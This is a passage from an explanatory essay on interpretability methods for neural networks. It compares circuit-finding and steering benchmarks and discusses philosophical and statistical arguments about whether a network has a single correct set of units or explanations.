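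Averaging gradients along a path between activations did well in all three columns, but for the other methods, results on the planted circuit were a poor predictor of results in the other two columns. Patching every connection did worse than random on the planted circuit but best on GPT-2. The similarity method tied with one of the gradient methods on the planted circuit but did far worse on the ordinary models. One possible explanation is that results from one small artificial network don't carry over to other models. Another is that a circuit can reproduce a model's output while containing many wrong connections. On the ordinary models, the comparison also favours methods that use patching, because MIB uses patching to compute CMD.

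The learned mask, the only external module in this table, had no advantage over the best gradient estimates. Circuits of whole components scored worse than circuits of connections, partly because MIB counts a head as all of its outgoing connections when measuring circuit size. In the shared task, averaging four methods raised CPR on GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. By that measure, the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than GPT-2 does, so they perform the task well but reproduce the model's behavior poorly.

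Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and that each runs only one algorithm. A method that fails on such simple networks can still give faithful results on large ones, although they argue otherwise. For example, estimates from a single gradient did poorly on their networks, possibly because training to perfect accuracy had left very small gradients, but the same kind of estimate did well with patching on GPT-2. Their training also rules out some of the difficulties of ordinary networks, such as backup components. If a backup restored the old answer after a swap, the output would no longer match the program's, so training would remove the backup.

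InterpBench has not tested SAEs either, because its networks have too few features for the results to mean much. So far, planted networks have provided more evidence about methods for choosing among native components than about learned units.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared units on two tasks in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For detection, a unit had to distinguish text containing a concept from text without it. For steering, the researchers added the unit's direction to the activations, and a language model gave the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

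AxBench uses 500 concepts from published labels of SAE latents, with 144 generated training examples for each. The paper introduces ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model toward it. LoRA, another method it tests, fine-tunes a model by training small additions to the weights.

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
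| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels explain much of the earlier poor score. It didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. Good detection is also weak evidence about the network, because a classifier that used only word counts, not activations, scored 0.914.

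Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the result for SAEs. They matched latents to the tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and found that the selected latents steered almost as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches in each forum, after filtering for latents likely to affect the output. Their results show that some latents steer well, whereas Wu and colleagues tested how well an SAE works for concepts chosen in advance.

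Jørgensen and Hansen also propose that successful steering would confirm a latent's "ground truth" label, but successful steering is not enough to confirm it. Leaving aside later layers and normalisation, adding αw to the residual stream changes a token's logit by α(w·u), where u is the token's output vector. If w·u is 0.1 and α is 50, the logit rises by 5, which multiplies the token's odds relative to an unaffected token by about 150. This happens even if the model's activations never vary along w on real inputs. The researcher also chooses α and keeps whichever value works best.

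Failure to steer is also only weak evidence against a unit's faithfulness. A network may use a direction to recognise bridges in its input even if adding that direction doesn't make it write about bridges. Even when the network does use a direction to write, pushing it too far may ruin the fluency score. RAVEL and MIB bear more directly on faithfulness than AxBench does because they swap a unit's values between real inputs, which gives the unit a value that it takes naturally.

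## Is there a single correct set of units to find?

RAVEL and MIB score a unit by whether swapping its value changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Two quite different sets of units could both score perfectly, and then we couldn't tell from the scores which set the network uses. Philosophers met this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

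### The rock that runs every program

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) explains the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, using the example of a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's surroundings keep affecting it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we call its states in the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇, and define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", then the rock goes through ABABABA, just like a machine that alternates between A and B. The same method works for any other sequence.

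Chalmers replies that a real implementation must also behave correctly in situations that didn't arise. If the machine has a rule that C leads to D, the rock must have a state that counts as C and would lead to D, even if the rock never enters it. Putnam's labels cover only a single run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a related objection by Jack Copeland, that Putnam picks the computation first and then divides the rock's history to fit it.

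However, Chalmers found that getting the hypothetical cases right isn't enough. A device could always output zero but keep a record of every input. Each history of inputs would put the device in a different physical state, so we could label that state with the state a program would have reached after the same inputs. The labels would then be correct even for inputs that never arrived. (The device also needs a dial whose settings can stand for states that the program wouldn't otherwise reach.) By this standard, the device implements a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result.

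Chalmers therefore describes a computation as an interaction between several parts, and requires each part to correspond to its own region of the physical system. Few systems have the structure to meet this requirement. Some false implementations remain possible in principle, but they would soon have to grow larger than the known universe. Chalmers also warns that the requirement becomes ineffective if the value of each part may depend on the whole system through an arbitrary mapping. Interpretability researchers allow something close to this when they look for a variable in a whole activation vector instead of in particular neurons.

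### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for neural networks. They replace the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) with any reversible function φ, with a separate one for each layer. They prove that some choice of φ then gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

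- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its neurons to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumption about different activations serves the same purpose as the record of inputs in Chalmers's device. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption almost certainly holds for a randomly initialised transformer, ignoring rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but they expect it to hold for most language models in practice.

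A small example illustrates the proof. A network outputs whether two inputs are both true, and the algorithm has a variable v that stores the first input. Each input pair has its own activation vector, so φ can map that vector to a label with two parts, the value of v and the identity of the whole input. The label for (false, true) is "v = false, input (false, true)". Copying v from (true, true) changes this to "v = true, input (false, true)". No real input has that label, so we can have φ⁻¹ map it to any unused activation vector that makes the network output "true", as the algorithm would. Doing this for every mismatched label gives a perfect score. The same construction works for any other variable.

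The definition doesn't require φ to be smooth or easy to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also tested maps that they could train, using reversible neural networks as φ. They began with the equality task from the original DAS experiments, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. Scores fell substantially in the third layer with rotations but were almost perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex map still scored over 80% in untrained networks.

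They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name-completion task. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB ("A and B … A gave to") or ABBA. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training. A rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

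A random model can't complete the sentences, so it doesn't run the algorithm in any useful sense. As with probes on random networks, the map presumably learned the pattern itself, along with activations that produce the required name. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that it can be found, and the trained maps didn't fit every algorithm. In the equality task, every kind of map scored around 50% on an algorithm with a variable that copies the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

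### Counting explanations in tiny networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that many explanations can remain even if we give up learned maps and consider only neurons. Its main example is a network trained to compute XOR. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to list every circuit in it.

They first deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations and the gates feeding into it. They found 536 such interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

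The researchers also worked from algorithm to network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". They took two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped the denser circuits in these experiments.

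Not all of these explanations are real rivals. The researchers count the same algorithm in two places as a conflict, but a network with redundant copies may run it in both. It is harder to explain how two different algorithms could both match perfectly. This may be partly because XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so few swaps could distinguish the algorithms. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once, though it stopped falling significantly beyond four gates.

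A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone. More realistic data therefore doesn't remove the problem, though those layers had only three neurons each. Nobody can list every valid circuit in a large language model, so we don't know how many explanations of one would pass the same tests.

### Restricting the map

The usual response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The architecture gives a reason for this restriction. Attention heads and MLP neurons begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream so, leaving normalisation aside, they can read a direction in a single step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

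Smaller networks can store variables non-linearly. Geiger and his co-authors describe recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence, which store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no linear subspace can separate them. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss how these networks work.

The Pythia results suggest linearity but don't establish it. The rotation's score followed the model's progress, while the non-linear score was high from the start. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linearity but admit that they can't justify it formally. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task. Linear searches can also produce false positives, such as the direction in GPT-2's MLP.

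Another option is to allow any map but penalise complexity. The complexity a map needs does differ between networks, since simpler maps were enough once the models had been trained for longer. But nobody has found a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and researchers had already failed to settle the same question for probes.

The choice of complexity measure can also determine in advance which units are selected. If a simple map is one with few non-zero coefficients, a single neuron is as simple as possible and a direction spread over a thousand neurons is complex. Preferring single neurons makes some sense inside an MLP, where neurons form a privileged basis, but none in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

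The strictest restriction allows no map, so each variable must correspond to a group of neurons. This generally gave the lowest scores in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. Researchers who use these native units can't choose directions, but they can still group and interpret the neurons in many ways. The XOR networks had thousands of explanations without any rotation.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

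Sutter and colleagues found that their powerful non-linear map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that works like a lookup table would fail this way, because it has no entry for a new name. However, the maps had done well on other held-out sentences, so the result depends on how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Tests with new names and templates had also failed to expose the false direction in GPT-2. A failure to generalise is therefore good evidence against a unit, but success on one kind of new input isn't enough to confirm it.

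Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their answer. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the two match, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a network will do in cases they haven't tried. If a child solves the equality task by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the results, we can predict the child will also succeed with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. We couldn't predict this from an arbitrary table of shapes and faces.

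They cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on unusual versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira. They think this kind of success requires units "native to how the system works". Besides neurons, these could include directions or curved surfaces in activation space, if the network uses them to handle new inputs. In the original equality experiment, a rotation revealed variables that weren't found using groups of individual neurons, so directions were the best candidates for native units.

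### What counts as use

One could instead require that later parts of the network use the unit. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a component represents a property in a given task, and suggests ways to test them with probes. The component must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform the task. The component must also be able to misrepresent the property, so that a mistake there can explain a mistake in the output.

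The condition of use excludes a neuron that fires on French text but has no outgoing connections. It is harder to apply when researchers may redraw the boundaries between components. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit with two internal variables for the equality task:

D₁ = whether the first pair is equal

D₂ = whether the two pairs are alike

The output copies D₂, so nothing uses D₁. We can replace D₂ with a new variable, B₂, which is true when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. B₂ records whether the second pair is equal. For example, if the pairs are alike and the first is equal, the second must be equal too, and the other three cases work the same way. In the new description, the circuit compares each pair separately and then combines the results, so both comparisons affect the output.

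The two descriptions contain the same information but differ on whether the circuit uses its comparison of the first pair. To change that comparison in the new description, a researcher has to set D₁ and also alter what D₂ computes. Someone who allows only direct changes to the original variables will reject the new description, while Geiger and colleagues accept it as an implementation in their minimal sense. Testing whether the circuit uses a unit therefore isn't enough to determine the units, because the result depends on which interventions the researcher allows.

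Misrepresentation raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a network treats one particular unequal pair as equal and then gives the wrong answer. This seems to be a misrepresentation if we define the variable as "equal", but if we define it as "equal, or this particular pair", the network always represents it correctly. To call the case an error, we have to prefer a simple description that fits almost perfectly to a contrived one that fits exactly.

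*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success in a task. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because doing so makes claims about representation less general. On Harding's account, a direction could represent tense in one task and nothing in another. The objection is somewhat persuasive if the goal is a single list of a model's units, but a unit's measured importance does often change with the task. None of Harding's conditions favours neurons over directions.

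### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, which may be wrong, and other explanations may fit the data equally well. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. An analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found "activity" related to the emotions in the pictures.

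Under this proposal, the researcher specifies which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to score a wrong answer. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

D measures the difference between the two answers. If D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the questions are interchange interventions, then 1 − L(e) is the interchange intervention accuracy. Statisticians call the problem identifiable when only one explanation has the lowest risk, apart from harmless differences such as a rotation. If several explanations tie for the lowest risk, the researcher should report all of them, not just the one the method found.

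For instance, suppose a network carries its input to the output by two redundant routes and outputs "true" if either route is true. On ordinary inputs, three explanations always predict the output correctly: it copies route 1, it copies route 2, or it is true when either route is true. Now suppose half of the questions are experiments in which the input is true and the researcher sets one route to false, choosing each route equally often. The network still outputs "true". Each copying explanation is wrong on half of these experiments, so its risk is 0.25, while the risk of the third explanation remains zero.

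Asking more varied questions can therefore rule out rival explanations. In a real network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them, and unnatural interventions cause their own problems. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always help either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so any fair measure of simplicity ranks them equally.

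The paper also recommends running every method on null models. If a trained network scores higher than 20 randomised ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The non-linear maps for Pythia would have failed this test. But two incompatible explanations of a trained network can both pass, in which case the test doesn't show which is correct.

A researcher who considers only neurons has restricted which explanations are allowed. The restriction may be sensible, but it is an assumption, and finding a good explanation in terms of neurons doesn't rule out an equally good one in terms of directions.

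### More than one correct description

Perhaps more than one set of units can be correct. Chalmers accepts that most physical systems implement several automata at once, which Shagrir calls simultaneous implementation. Whether a system implements a particular automaton is still an objective question, and our purposes only determine which of the true descriptions we use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly denies that a network has one correct explanation, but holds that the best explanation is objective once someone has fixed the questions, the candidates and the measure of error.

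*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison suits some cases, such as two sets of coordinates for the residual stream, which can describe exactly the same computation. But many competing explanations of a network have only agreed on the tests run so far. If they predict different results for a further swap, at least one of them is wrong about that swap.

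When several descriptions survive, the best units can depend on the purpose. A researcher who wants to change a city's continent without changing its language may do best with a learned direction, as in RAVEL. Someone who wants to account for everything an MLP computes has a good reason to start from neurons, because anyone who uses rotated coordinates has to rotate back before applying the nonlinearity. This holds even if a concept that interests us is spread over many neurons.
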